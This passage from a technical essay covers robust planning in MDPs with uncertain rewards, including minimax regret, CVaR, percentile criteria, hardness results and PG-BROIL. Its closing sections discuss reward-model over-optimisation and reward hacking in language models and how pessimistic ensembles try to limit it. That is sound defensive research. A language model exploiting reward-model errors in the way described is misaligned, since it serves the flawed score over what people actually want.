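| | H1: X is harmful | H2: Y is harmful | H3: neither | Largest regret |
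|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Route B | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Route C | 7 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| A with probability 0.375, B with 0.625 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 0 | 3.75 |

The best single route by regret is B, whereas by maximin it was C. The best mixture by regret also reverses the maximin proportions. Even the best route returns only 6 under H2, so a bad choice gives up less return there than under H1. The regret mixture has a worst-case return of 2.25, compared with 3.75 for the maximin mixture, but the maximin mixture has a largest regret of 6.25.

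Regan and Boutilier prefer regret because it compares a policy only with what other policies could have earned under the same reward function. It also needs no reference point, because any constant added to a reward function cancels out. One objection is that regret depends on options nobody would choose. Suppose a fourth route returns 20 under H2 and −100 otherwise. Its own largest regret is 110, but it raises the best return under H2 to 20. The largest regrets of A, B and C become 14, 20 and 17, so A becomes the best single route.

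With a finite list of reward functions, minimax regret takes little more work than maximin. The planner first computes the best return $V^*_i$ for each reward function $r_i$, then solves

$$\min_{\mu \ge 0,\ \delta}\ \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^*_i - \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, r_i(s,a) \le \delta \ \text{ for every } i$$

with the usual flow constraints. For 100 reward functions and the problem with 10,000 states, the first step takes about an hour at 36 seconds each.

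The problem is much harder when the reward can lie anywhere in a polytope. A linear program can find the lowest return of a fixed policy, because that return is linear in the reward. The policy's largest regret is the maximum, over the polytope, of the best achievable return minus the policy's own return. The best achievable return is a maximum of linear functions, so this difference is convex in the reward and reaches its maximum at a corner of the polytope. But there may be exponentially many corners, and moving uphill from one to the next can end at a corner where regret is not largest.

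Computing the largest regret of even a single policy can be NP-hard. Suppose a robot starts in one of $n$ rooms, all equally likely, and goes left for a reward of $x_i$ or right for $1 - x_i$. If it tosses a coin to choose, its expected reward is 1/2 whatever the values of $x_i$. The best policy earns the average of the larger reward in each room, which reaches 1 only if every $x_i$ is 0 or 1. The coin-tossing policy therefore has a largest regret of 1/2 exactly when the limits on the reward allow a solution made up of 0s and 1s. Those limits can encode any logical formula. For example, "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$" becomes $x_1 + (1 - x_2) + x_3 \ge 1$. Computing the policy's largest regret would therefore solve the satisfiability problem. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* credits Xu and Mannor with a 2009 proof that finding the minimax-regret policy is also NP-hard.

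### Generating only the constraints that matter

Regan and Boutilier avoid listing the corners by building up a short list of reward functions:

1. Solve the linear program for the reward functions on the current list.
2. Find the reward function in the polytope that gives the resulting policy its largest regret.
3. If this regret is no larger than the linear program's value, stop. Otherwise, add the reward function to the list and return to step 1.

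Suppose the set contains H1, H2, H3 and all their averages, and the list starts with H1 alone. The program chooses Route B, with a regret of 0. Step 2 finds H2, under which B has a regret of 6. With H1 and H2 on the list, the program returns the mixture, with a regret of 3.75. No reward function in the set gives this mixture a larger regret, so the method stops without adding H3.

In each round, the value from step 1 is a lower bound on the true minimax regret, and the regret from step 2 is an upper bound. After the first round here, the minimax regret must lie between 0 and 6. A planner can stop when it can tolerate the remaining gap.

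The method usually needs few rounds, but step 2 takes a lot of computation. It is a mixed-integer program with one yes-or-no variable for each state-action pair, so the problem with 10,000 states has 40,000 of them. As with the maximin program, Bellman backups can't replace it.

To save time, Regan and Boutilier drop the requirement that those variables be whole numbers, which leaves a linear program. The reward function it returns still satisfies the limits, so the policy could actually incur that regret, but another reward function may give a larger regret, in which case the method can stop too early. It is therefore safer to solve the exact version of step 2 for the final policy, or at least to try many other reward functions.

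### Listing the policies that could be best

A second approach lists policies instead of reward functions. A policy is nondominated if it is the best one for at least one reward function in the set. Any plan's largest regret comes from comparing it with a nondominated policy. Once the planner has listed all the nondominated policies, it can use linear programming to find the worst reward function for each comparison, and duality combines these linear programs into one.

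Routes A and B are nondominated in the example, but Route C is dominated because A or B returns more than 3 under every weighted average of the three hypotheses. A minimax-regret plan never needs a dominated policy, since some mixture of the other policies does better under every reward function in the set. Here the maximin mixture beats Route C under all three hypotheses.

*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* describes a way to find the nondominated policies. The reward space divides into regions, and each nondominated policy is optimal in one of them. The algorithm starts in one region, computes its borders, and solves the MDP for a reward function on the other side of each border. Its running time is proportional to the number of nondominated policies and polynomial in the number of states and actions. In experiments, it was orders of magnitude faster than an earlier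 algorithm, πWitness, which compared each candidate with all the policies it had already found.

Both algorithms are slow when there are many nondominated policies. In the example with $n$ rooms, if each $x_i$ can take any value between 0 and 1, every combination of left and right is optimal for some reward function, so twenty rooms have about a million nondominated policies. The algorithms are more promising when the reward depends on only a few uncertain weights, since many of these combinations may never be optimal.

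### Requiring one fixed plan

The linear programs for maximin, minimax regret and CVaR can all return randomised policies. Requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem NP-hard even with two reward functions and no chance events.

Suppose a robot follows a route with several stages and chooses between two links at each stage. At a stage labelled 5, one link carries a penalty of 5 under the first reward function and none under the second, and the other link does the reverse. If the labels are 3, 5 and 8, the robot can incur 3 + 5 under the first reward function and 8 under the second, so its worst-case penalty is 8. If they are 3, 5 and 9, the lowest worst-case penalty is 9. In general, the lowest worst-case penalty equals half the total exactly when the labels split into two groups with equal sums, and deciding whether they do is an NP-complete problem called partition. A robot that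 can randomise does not have to solve this problem, because tossing a coin at every stage gives an expected penalty of half the total under both reward functions.

Minimax regret is hard for the same reason. A robot that knew the right reward function would incur no penalty, so the regret of a robot that doesn't know it equals its penalty here. If the two reward functions are equally likely, the CVaR for the worst 50% equals the worst-case penalty, so CVaR is hard too.

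As in the best-of-$K$ problem, the hardness with two reward functions comes from numbers with many digits, so a planner can avoid it by tracking the total reward under each function and rounding. This stops working when there are many reward functions. Suppose each stage sets one variable of a logical formula to true or false, and each clause has its own reward function, which gives 1 for every setting that satisfies the clause. A path that earns at least 1 under every reward function is then a satisfying assignment. The returns are small whole numbers, so even approximating the best worst-case return to within less than 1/2 is NP-hard.

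People who need fixed plans they can check in advance may be able to prepare more than one. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, consider a rescue team that trains for several possible layouts of a disaster area and learns the true layout just before it sets out. The team prepares $k$ deterministic policies and then uses the best one. In the route example, a single route has a regret of at least 6, but preparing both A and B reduces it to 0 if the robot learns which hypothesis is true before it leaves.

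The problem is NP-hard even when $k = 1$. Lutz and colleagues solve it exactly with an algorithm called KAPS, which searches over ways to divide the candidate MDPs into $k$ groups, and then over policies for each group. Twenty candidates can form two groups in 524,287 ways, so KAPS has to discard most of these groupings early. If two candidates force a large regret when they share a policy, adding others to their group can't reduce it. In every benchmark, the largest reduction in regret came from adding a second policy, and regret often fell close to zero. These results depend on the team learning which candidate is correct before it starts, so a robot that never finds out whether X or Y is harmful gains nothing from having both routes ready.

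### Percentiles

A percentile criterion scores each policy by the highest return it reaches with at least a stated probability over the reward functions, then chooses the policy with the highest score. Regan and Boutilier describe a version by Delage and Mannor as somewhat less pessimistic than maximin. In the route example, a 90% criterion selects Route A, which returns at least 6 unless X is harmful. An 80% criterion selects Route B, which returns 10 unless Y is harmful. Unlike CVaR, the percentile criterion ignores how bad the remaining 20% of cases are, so it would still select Route B if crossing harmful ground returned −1,000 instead of 0.

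Percentiles are also harder to optimise. At 80%, Route A scores 6 and Route B scores 10, but choosing between them by coin toss scores 5, because the mixture returns 5 under H1 and 3 under H2. If a planner starts at Route A and gradually shifts probability to Route B, its score would fall, and it might stop before reaching Route B. CVaR never scores a mixture below both of its parts.

The general problem is NP-hard, as a small example helps to show. Five people work in a ring of offices, and each pair of neighbours shares a thermostat but disagrees about the right setting. A robot works for one of the five, each equally likely as far as it knows. Its return is 0 if both of that person's thermostats are right and negative otherwise. No two neighbours can both have the setting they want, so the robot can satisfy at most two people, and its chance of a return of 0 is at most 40%. Randomising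 doesn't help, since any chance of a wrong setting makes the expected return negative. In a general network of people and thermostats, the best plan satisfies the largest group in which no two people share a thermostat. Finding this group is the independent set problem, which is NP-hard.

Percentile planning becomes tractable if the rewards have a joint normal distribution with mean $\bar r$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The return is linear in the reward, so it is normal too, and the return that the policy reaches with the stated probability is

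$$\sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\,\bar r(s,a) \;-\; z\sqrt{\mu^\top \Sigma\, \mu}$$

where $z$ is 1.28 for a probability of 90%. For probabilities of at least 50%, this is a concave function of the occupancy measure. Maximising it is a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that standard solvers handle to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. Replacing 1.28 with 1.75 gives the CVaR for the worst 10%.

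Under the formula, spreading risk brings the 90% return closer to the mean. Suppose the rewards per step on two surfaces are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. Five steps on one surface put the 90% return 6.4 below the mean, while 2.5 expected steps on each put it only 4.5 below.

But uncertainty about a reward is often far from normally distributed. If crossing some ground has a penalty of 10 with probability 0.1 and no penalty otherwise, the mean reward is −1 and the standard deviation is 3. A normal approximation puts the average of the worst 10% of outcomes at −6.3, but the true value is −10.

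### When the transitions are uncertain too

So far, the transition probabilities have been known. If they are uncertain, the planner can still use Bellman backups, provided that the possible transitions out of one state don't depend on those out of another. This condition is called s-rectangularity. The stronger condition of (s,a)-rectangularity requires independence between actions as well, and then the backup is

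$$v_{\text{new}}(s) = \max_a \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s')\, v_{\text{old}}(s') \Big]$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains the possible distributions over next states. In the three-state example from the first section, suppose action 1 reaches the good state with a probability somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8. The first backup then uses 0.6 and gives action 1 a value of 0.54 instead of 0.72.

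Rectangularity is often unrealistic. Rain makes all the roads slippery together, but a rectangular set also includes the case in which each road is slippery exactly when the robot reaches it. The resulting plan can be too pessimistic, as can a plan from the step-wise rule for rewards.

Modelling the links between states accurately can make it NP-hard even to evaluate a fixed policy. Grand-Clément proves this using tours. An agent with no choices earns 1 whenever it is at its home site, and an adversary chooses how the agent moves between $n$ connected sites. The probabilities of moving into each site must sum to 1, which ties the states together. The adversary minimises the return by keeping the agent away from home for as long as possible. With four sites and $\gamma = 0.9$, it can reduce the return to 2.91 only if some tour visits all four and comes back. If the sites are connected only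 in two separate pairs, the agent comes home every second step and earns 5.26. Deciding whether such a tour exists is NP-complete.

Uncertain rewards can restore the hardness even when the set is convex and s-rectangular. In another of Grand-Clément's constructions (he acknowledges that he found the proof using ChatGPT), the adversary chooses the probabilities $x_j$ of moving to each site $j$ in a network. The reward for reaching a site is minus the total probability of its neighbours. The expected reward is therefore

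$$-\sum_{i,j \text{ connected}} x_i x_j$$

where the sum counts each connected pair in both orders. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, its lowest value is $-1 + 1/\omega$, where $\omega$ is the size of the largest clique, a group of sites that are all connected to each other. If the largest clique is a triangle, the adversary spreads the probability equally over its corners and the value is −2/3. Finding the largest clique is NP-hard, so evaluating this policy is too.

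The difficulty comes from multiplying an uncertain probability by an uncertain reward that depends on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, the product disappears, and robust backups work for any convex, compact, s-rectangular set. Rewards and transitions that vary independently at every state and action also avoid the problem, even if the sets aren't convex.

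A posterior sample of reward functions satisfies neither condition, because each sampled function assigns rewards to all the states together. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that combining a finite list of cost functions with (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty about the transitions makes even near-optimal planning NP-hard. To protect against a few transition errors, a planner therefore can't simply add them to the maximin program. It can apply the step-wise rule, which makes the rewards rectangular but may be much too cautious.

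Local search is also unreliable here. Kitamura and colleagues refute earlier claims, including one in a paper Kitamura co-wrote, that a standard descent method finds near-optimal policies for general sets of models. Their counterexample has three states and two possible sets of transitions. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505, and every small change to the policy raises that cost, although another policy costs only 0.1. They prove that the method works when the transitions are known and only the costs are uncertain, provided every state has some chance of being the starting state.

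Rectangularity isn't enough to make regret tractable. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) shows that even certifying the largest regret of one given policy is coNP-hard in (s,a)-rectangular models, which means it is at least as hard as proving that a logical formula has no satisfying assignment. The same uncertain transitions affect both the policy and the alternative it is compared with, so an adversary can't simply choose the worst transition for the policy at each state.

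*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) describes a dynamic programming method as exact for independent uncertainties, but this appears to be wrong. Suppose a robot can leave for a cost of 1 or enter a corridor with two exits, each of which independently costs 0 or 2. If it enters and takes the first exit, its largest possible regret is 2, which occurs when the first exit costs 2 and the second is free. But the dynamic program lets the adversary choose the costs again at every step. At the first step, the adversary can make both exits cost 2, so entering adds 1 to the regret. At the next step, it can make the second exit free, so taking the first exit adds 2. The total is 3, which no single set of costs can produce.

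The method still gives an upper bound on regret, so any error is a cautious overestimate. Rigter and colleagues also offer a version for dependent uncertainties that lets the adversary choose only every $n$ steps. A larger $n$ reduces the overestimate but takes more computation.

Another kind of hardness can arise when modellers allow all transition probabilities within some distance of an estimate, as they often do. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, 2026) studies such sets with (s,a)-rectangularity and a fixed discount factor. If the distance is the sum of the absolute differences or the largest difference, policy iteration finds exact values in strongly polynomial time. With Euclidean distance, finding exact values is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a whole number, which has no known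 polynomial-time algorithm. Value iteration still approximates the values well, so this hardness matters only to someone who needs an exact comparison.

### Risk from chance events

An agent that knows its reward function can still get a low return by chance. Criteria such as the variance of the return, or its CVaR over chance events, measure this risk separately from uncertainty about the reward.

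The occupancy measure doesn't contain enough information to compute either one. In the earlier example of an agent that moves left or right twice, two policies had the same occupancies but combined their moves differently within a run. If left earns 1 and right earns −1, with no discounting, tossing a coin for each move gives a total reward with variance 2, while tossing once for the first move and then going the other way gives a variance of 0.

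Even deciding whether some policy gives a total reward with zero variance is NP-hard. With probability 1/2, the robot receives a fixed payment of $L$. Otherwise, it goes through a list of numbers and chooses which to collect. The variance is zero only if the numbers it collects always add up to $L$, so deciding whether such a policy exists would solve the subset-sum problem.

For CVaR, the subset-sum proof for the best-of-$K$ problem works with small changes. With probability 1/2, the agent immediately receives a reward of $L + 1$, which fixes the threshold $\sigma$ for the worst 50% at $L + 1$. Otherwise, the agent chooses between a fixed reward and a coin flip as before, but the fixed reward is now $1 - \eta$, slightly less than the coin flip's average. Because CVaR penalises shortfalls, the fixed reward is the better choice exactly when some subset adds up to $L$.

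State augmentation removes the difficulty if there are few possible totals. For CVaR, the planner includes in the state how much more the agent needs to reach $\sigma$, and penalises any shortfall at the end. Suppose $\sigma = 10$ and the last decision is between a certain 4 and a coin flip for 0 or 10. An agent that has earned 5 so far should take the certain 4, which leaves an expected shortfall of 1 instead of 2.5. An agent that has earned nothing should flip the coin, which leaves an expected shortfall of 5 instead of 6.

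With 20 steps and whole-number rewards from 0 to 10, the amount still needed takes at most 201 values, so the problem with 10,000 states grows to about 2 million states. One backward calculation covers every possible $\sigma$, and the planner picks the best $\sigma$ at the end. If the totals have too many digits, the planner can round the rewards, with the same bound on the loss as in the best-of-$K$ problem.

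To handle variance, the planner adds the running total of rewards to the state. It can then use linear programming to minimise the average squared return for each required mean. But penalising variance also penalises returns above the mean. If one plan always returns 10 and another returns 10 or 12 with equal probability, an agent that maximises the mean minus twice the variance chooses the first, although the second never does worse.

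Handling reward uncertainty and bad luck in a single CVaR is much harder. If the agent can't see its rewards, the planner has to track a running total under every candidate reward function. With 201 possible totals per candidate, three candidates give about 8 million combinations for each state, and 100 candidates give far too many to compute.

An alternative that takes less computation is to apply CVaR at every backup. This is equivalent to planning against an adversary with an (s,a)-rectangular set of transitions, so dynamic programming works, but the caution compounds with each step. If CVaR averages over the worst 10% of outcomes, the adversary can multiply a transition's probability by up to 10 at each step. Over five steps, a run with a probability of one in 100,000 can be treated as certain, while the CVaR of the whole return would give it a weight of at most one in 10,000.

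### Criteria and their complexity

All entries are for flat MDPs. "Polynomial" includes methods that reach any desired accuracy in polynomial time, with the discount factor held fixed if the method uses backups.

| Criterion | Assumptions | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | Finite list of rewards, known transitions | Polynomial: one plan per reward, then a linear program |
| Minimax regret | Polytope of rewards, known transitions | NP-hard; polynomial once the nondominated policies are listed |
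| Maximin or minimax regret | Deterministic policy, two or more rewards | NP-hard |
| Percentile over rewards | Finite list of rewards | NP-hard |
| Percentile over rewards | Normal rewards, probability of at least 50% | Polynomial: a second-order cone program |
| Worst-case return | Uncertain transitions that link different states | NP-hard even to evaluate a policy |
| Worst-case return | Convex, compact, s-rectangular set; rewards independent of the next state | Polynomial for sets with a tractable description |
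| Worst-case return | As above, but rewards depend on the next state | NP-hard even to evaluate a policy |
| Worst-case return | (s,a)-rectangular transitions and a finite list of rewards | NP-hard even to approximate |
| Minimax regret | (s,a)-rectangular transitions | coNP-hard even to certify one policy |
| Variance or CVaR of the return | Known reward and transitions, finite horizon | NP-hard; polynomial if there are few possible totals |

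## Planning cautiously when the problem is too large to solve

The linear programs for maximin and CVaR have one variable for each pair of state and action. If the state is described by 40 yes-or-no features and there are 4 actions, that is 4.4 × 10¹² variables, far too many for any solver. A planner can still draw reward functions from the posterior, simulate a policy, and score each simulated run under every reward function drawn, but it can no longer guarantee that no other policy does better.

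In a flat problem, an exact planner can confirm a maximin value by solving for an averaged reward function. An approximate planner may miss the best return under that average, so the return it finds isn't an upper limit on what other plans could guarantee. People can still simulate the plan to estimate its return under each sampled reward function. They can then report, for example, that the plan's CVaR is about 12 for these samples, but not that 12 is the best possible.

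### Policy gradients for BROIL

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, maximise BROIL's objective without a linear program. That objective is $\lambda$ times the mean return plus $1-\lambda$ times the CVaR. Ordinary policy gradients already handle the mean, and the new method, PG-BROIL, adds a gradient for the CVaR. Each update has three steps:

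1. Run the current policy and estimate its return $J_i$ under every sampled reward function $r_i$.
2. Find the best threshold $\sigma^*$ in the CVaR formula. For a fixed policy, the graph of the formula against $\sigma$ consists of straight segments that meet at the returns $J_i$. One of those returns is therefore always a best threshold, and the planner can try them all.
3. Hold $\sigma^*$ fixed and differentiate. A reward function with a return above $\sigma^*$ has no shortfall, so it drops out. Each of the others contributes its own policy gradient, multiplied by $p_i/q$, where $p_i$ is its probability and $q$ is the worst fraction.

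Combining this with the gradient of the mean gives

$$\sum_i p_i \Big(\lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{q}\,\mathbf{1}[J_i \le \sigma^*]\Big) \nabla J_i$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the robot in the route example currently takes Route A, with returns of 0, 6 and 10 under the three hypotheses. Shifting probability to Route B raises the return under H1 at a rate of 10, lowers it under H2 at a rate of 6, and leaves H3 unchanged. The weights and the resulting slopes are

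| Objective | H1 | H2 | H3 | Slope towards Route B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean only | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | −0.2 |
| Half mean, half CVaR for the worst 30% | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.35 | −0.4 |
| CVaR for the worst 30% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | −0.7 |
| CVaR for the worst 10% | 1 | 0 | 0 | +10 |

Only the last objective moves the robot away from Route A, which agrees with the linear program.

Because return is linear in reward, the weighted sum of gradients equals the policy gradient for a weighted average of the reward functions. PG-BROIL is therefore ordinary policy gradient training on that average, with weights that change whenever the policy's worst cases change. The same simulated runs can be used to evaluate every reward function, so an update needs no more simulator calls with 2,000 reward functions than with 20.

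The changing weights can make training unstable. Under the CVaR for the worst 10%, the robot shifts towards Route B until it takes Route A with probability 0.625. There the worst hypothesis switches from H1 to H2, and the slope jumps from +10 to −6, so steps of a fixed size overshoot in both directions. Javed and colleagues found that training sometimes became unstable when $\lambda$ was close to 0, and they suspect this kind of jump. A smoother risk measure gave similar results. (Their formula also counts the full probability of the last reward function in the tail, even if only part of it fits within the worst fraction. Here, that would double the slope of −6 to −12.)

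### What PG-BROIL achieved in 2021

The first tests used a known distribution over rewards. In one, a simulated robot steered towards a goal past a grey region with an uncertain effect on its reward:

| Reward for entering the grey region | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The mean reward is +5, so a robot that maximises expected return should cross the region. (The paper's formula subtracts these numbers, but it is clear from the text that they are rewards.) With a high $\lambda$, the robot went straight through, and with a low $\lambda$, it took a longer path that almost entirely avoided the region. Both the mean and the CVaR were worse at $\lambda = 0$ than at $\lambda = 0.2$, so putting some weight on the mean improved even the worst cases.

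In other tests, the agent inferred the reward from demonstrations by people or programs. In TrashBot, a robot had to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border area. In Reacher, a robot arm had to reach a target without passing through a region that no demonstration entered. The comparison included three methods that imitate demonstrations, one that maximises the single most likely reward function, and one that maximises the posterior mean.

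| Method | TrashBot: pieces collected | TrashBot: steps in grey area | Reacher: steps at target | Reacher: steps in uncertain region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 39.9 | 11.3 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| RAIL (risk-averse GAIL) | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

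The TrashBot result shows that caution can improve performance on the main task. The robot had only three comparisons between demonstrations, and the better demonstrations tended to include more time in the white area, where the rubbish lay. The mean reward function therefore gave about as much weight to being in the white area as to collecting rubbish. Some sampled reward functions gave the white area a negative weight, so a robot that hedged against them had to collect rubbish. In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL averaged 23.9 points and no other method averaged more than 1.7.

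These comparisons somewhat favor PG-BROIL, because the results reported for TrashBot and Boxing use its best value of $\lambda$. TrashBot also used only 20 posterior samples, so its worst 5% was a single reward function. In a separate TrashBot comparison in the appendix, PG-BROIL spent 2.0 steps in the grey area instead of 0.1, though it still collected 9.2 pieces of trash. On Reacher, PG-BROIL was better at reaching the target than a policy trained on the mean reward, but the difference was small compared with the spread between episodes.

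### How many reward samples are enough

If a hypothesis about the reward has probability 0.001, there is a 90% chance that 100 independent samples will all miss it. With 2,000 samples the chance is 14%, and reducing it to 5% takes about 3,000. If none of the samples penalises a dangerous area, the planner treats crossing it as safe.

Even if the hypothesis does appear, the estimate depends heavily on how often. Suppose a plan returns −1,000 under this hypothesis and 10 otherwise. Its true CVaR for the worst 1% is −91. With 2,000 samples, the estimate is

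| Times the hypothesis appears | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated CVaR, worst 1% | 10 | −40.5 | −91 | −141.5 |

The worst 1% of 2,000 samples contains only 20 reward functions. If successive samples are so similar that ten are worth one independent sample, those 20 are worth only two. To have 20 independent samples in the worst fraction $q$, a planner needs $20/q$ independent samples in total, or 20,000 for the worst 0.1%. If the modeller can name the dangerous hypothesis, it takes less work to add it by hand with its correct probability, since BROIL does not require equal weights.

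As in Lavaland, taking the worst case over a whole trajectory reveals a route's full danger only if a single sample penalises every harmful thing on that route.

Suppose a route crosses ten unfamiliar terrain types, and each has an independent 10% chance of carrying a penalty of 10. Among 2,000 samples, the worst will most likely penalise five types, for a return of −50. Any given sample has a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of penalising all ten.

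Missing that combination hardly affects the CVaR if the penalties are independent. But suppose there is a 1% chance that one cause, such as a flood, makes all unfamiliar ground harmful. Then about 20 of the 2,000 samples should penalise all ten types, and the CVaR for the worst 1% is about −100. A prior that treats the types as independent would almost never produce such a sample. The modeller has to put the common cause into the prior, because drawing more samples from the wrong prior won't reveal it.

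### Pessimistic rewards for language models

Writing an answer with a language model is also planning in an MDP. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). The transitions are known and deterministic, so the only uncertainty is about the reward. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, which is too many states to list.

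The reward usually comes from a reward model, a neural network trained on people's comparisons of answers. Developers use it in two main ways. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes $N$ answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In fine-tuning, training changes the language model itself to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

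where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before fine-tuning. The second term measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the old model's, and $\beta$ now stands for the strength of this penalty.

Both uses can produce answers that score well because the reward model is wrong about them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes a standard measure of this over-optimisation, which is the gap between the training reward model's score and the score from a held-out reward model. If the task has a checkable answer, researchers can instead check whether accuracy falls as $N$ grows.

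An ensemble of $M$ reward models gives $M$ scores for each answer. The simplest ways to combine them are to take the mean, take the minimum, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are limits or approximations of one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big)$$

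Suppose an adversary chooses the members' probabilities to minimize the expected score plus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from equal probabilities. The formula gives that minimum. When $\beta$ is large, the adversary can change the probabilities only slightly, so the result is close to the mean score. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the result equals the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$.

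Suppose five members score an answer 8, 8, 8, 8 and 3. The mean is 7, the minimum is 3 and the sample variance is 5.

| | $\beta = 10$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula | 6.78 | 4.58 | 3.40 |
| Mean minus variance/(2β) | 6.75 | 4.50 | −3.00 |

If another answer gets 6 from every member, it ranks below the first answer by the mean but above it by the minimum. The variance rule can give a score below every member's, as it does at $\beta = 0.25$. With five members, its variance estimate also has a relative error of about 71%, even if the scores are normally distributed. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the rule for small ensembles, because finer features of the distribution are even harder to estimate. They set the two uses of $\beta$ equal for simplicity, but a developer can choose the degree of pessimism separately.

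These rules treat each answer separately, so the lowest score for a legal answer can come from one member and the lowest for a medical answer from another. Taking the minimum therefore resembles the step-wise rule for rewards. It gives one ordinary reward function that existing fine-tuning methods can maximise, but it can be more pessimistic than any single member. BROIL's CVaR would instead be based on the members under which the model does badly across all the prompts together.

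The three rules take the same amount of computation. With five members, best-of-512 needs 2,560 scores instead of 512, and fine-tuning needs five scores for every answer it generates. To save computation, members can share most of one network and differ only in the last layer. Another option is to fit a normal distribution to the last layer's weights, which gives a mean and a variance in a single pass. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the minimum to DPO by training several models and taking the lowest of the rewards implied by their answer probabilities.

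Hahami and colleagues trace the three rules to a 2024 paper by Coste and colleagues, which used ensembles of 3 to 10 members and found that the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions for best-of-N and fine-tuning, but also found that ensemble members can make the same mistakes.

### Errors that all members share

Suppose all five reward models in an ensemble learned from people who preferred longer answers. They might all give a long, wrong answer a 9 and a short, correct one scores between 6 and 8. The mean, the minimum and the variance rule would then all select the wrong answer.

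Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that an error shared by every member of an ensemble cannot be detected from the scores alone. If we raise the assumed true quality of an answer and lower every member's assumed error by the same amount, the scores stay the same, so they fit both accounts equally well. Disagreement between members measures only the errors that differ between them.

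Averaging removes only the errors that members don't share. If all members have the same error variance and any two members' errors have correlation $\rho$, averaging $M$ members gives the same error variance as averaging $M/(1+(M-1)\rho)$ independent ones. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, four members were worth about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, so even an unlimited number of members would be worth only 1.8. However, they measured errors against another learned judge. That judge's independent mistakes look like errors shared by all four members, so the true value may be higher than 1.5. It may be lower if the judge shares mistakes with the members.

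Searching over more answers makes the ensemble's remaining error more harmful. If errors are normally distributed, the selected answer's score overstates its quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln N}$ on average, where $v$ is the error variance of the ensemble's mean and $N$ is the number of answers searched. Suppose each member's error has variance 1, and four members with correlated errors reduce the variance only as much as 1.5 independent members would. The limit is then 2.1 at $N = 32$ and 2.9 at $N = 512$. With four independent members, the limit at $N = 512$ would be 1.8.

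Afrin and Shihab then compared ways of combining five judges. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and each method selected one answer per problem:

| Method | Correct answers selected, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| Mean of five | 12 |
| Minimum of five | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |

The pessimistic rules beat the mean by one problem, which is well within chance. Across all the judges, using the mean of five instead of a single judge raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The language model got only 3% of its answers right, so the experiment provides little evidence about stronger models. A pilot with three training runs was too small to show whether disagreement between judges is useful in fine-tuning.

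One reply to the objection is to make the ensemble's members differ more from one another. Afrin and Shihab cite Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that differences introduced before reward-model training help more than those introduced only during it. Another reply is to use evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a program that checks answers. With two outside measures whose errors are independent, researchers can estimate the shared error without mistaking one measure's noise for it. But with 80 pairs of answers, Afrin and Shihab's guaranteed bound was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful bound would require about 100,000 pairs.

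### Penalising unfamiliar answers

A system can also penalize unusual answers, whether or not its reward models disagree about them. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the internal features that a reward model computes for typical answers. The prediction error tends to be large for answers unlike those in training, so they subtract a multiple of it from the reward model's score. This method needs only one reward model, and the penalty takes about as much computation as the score.

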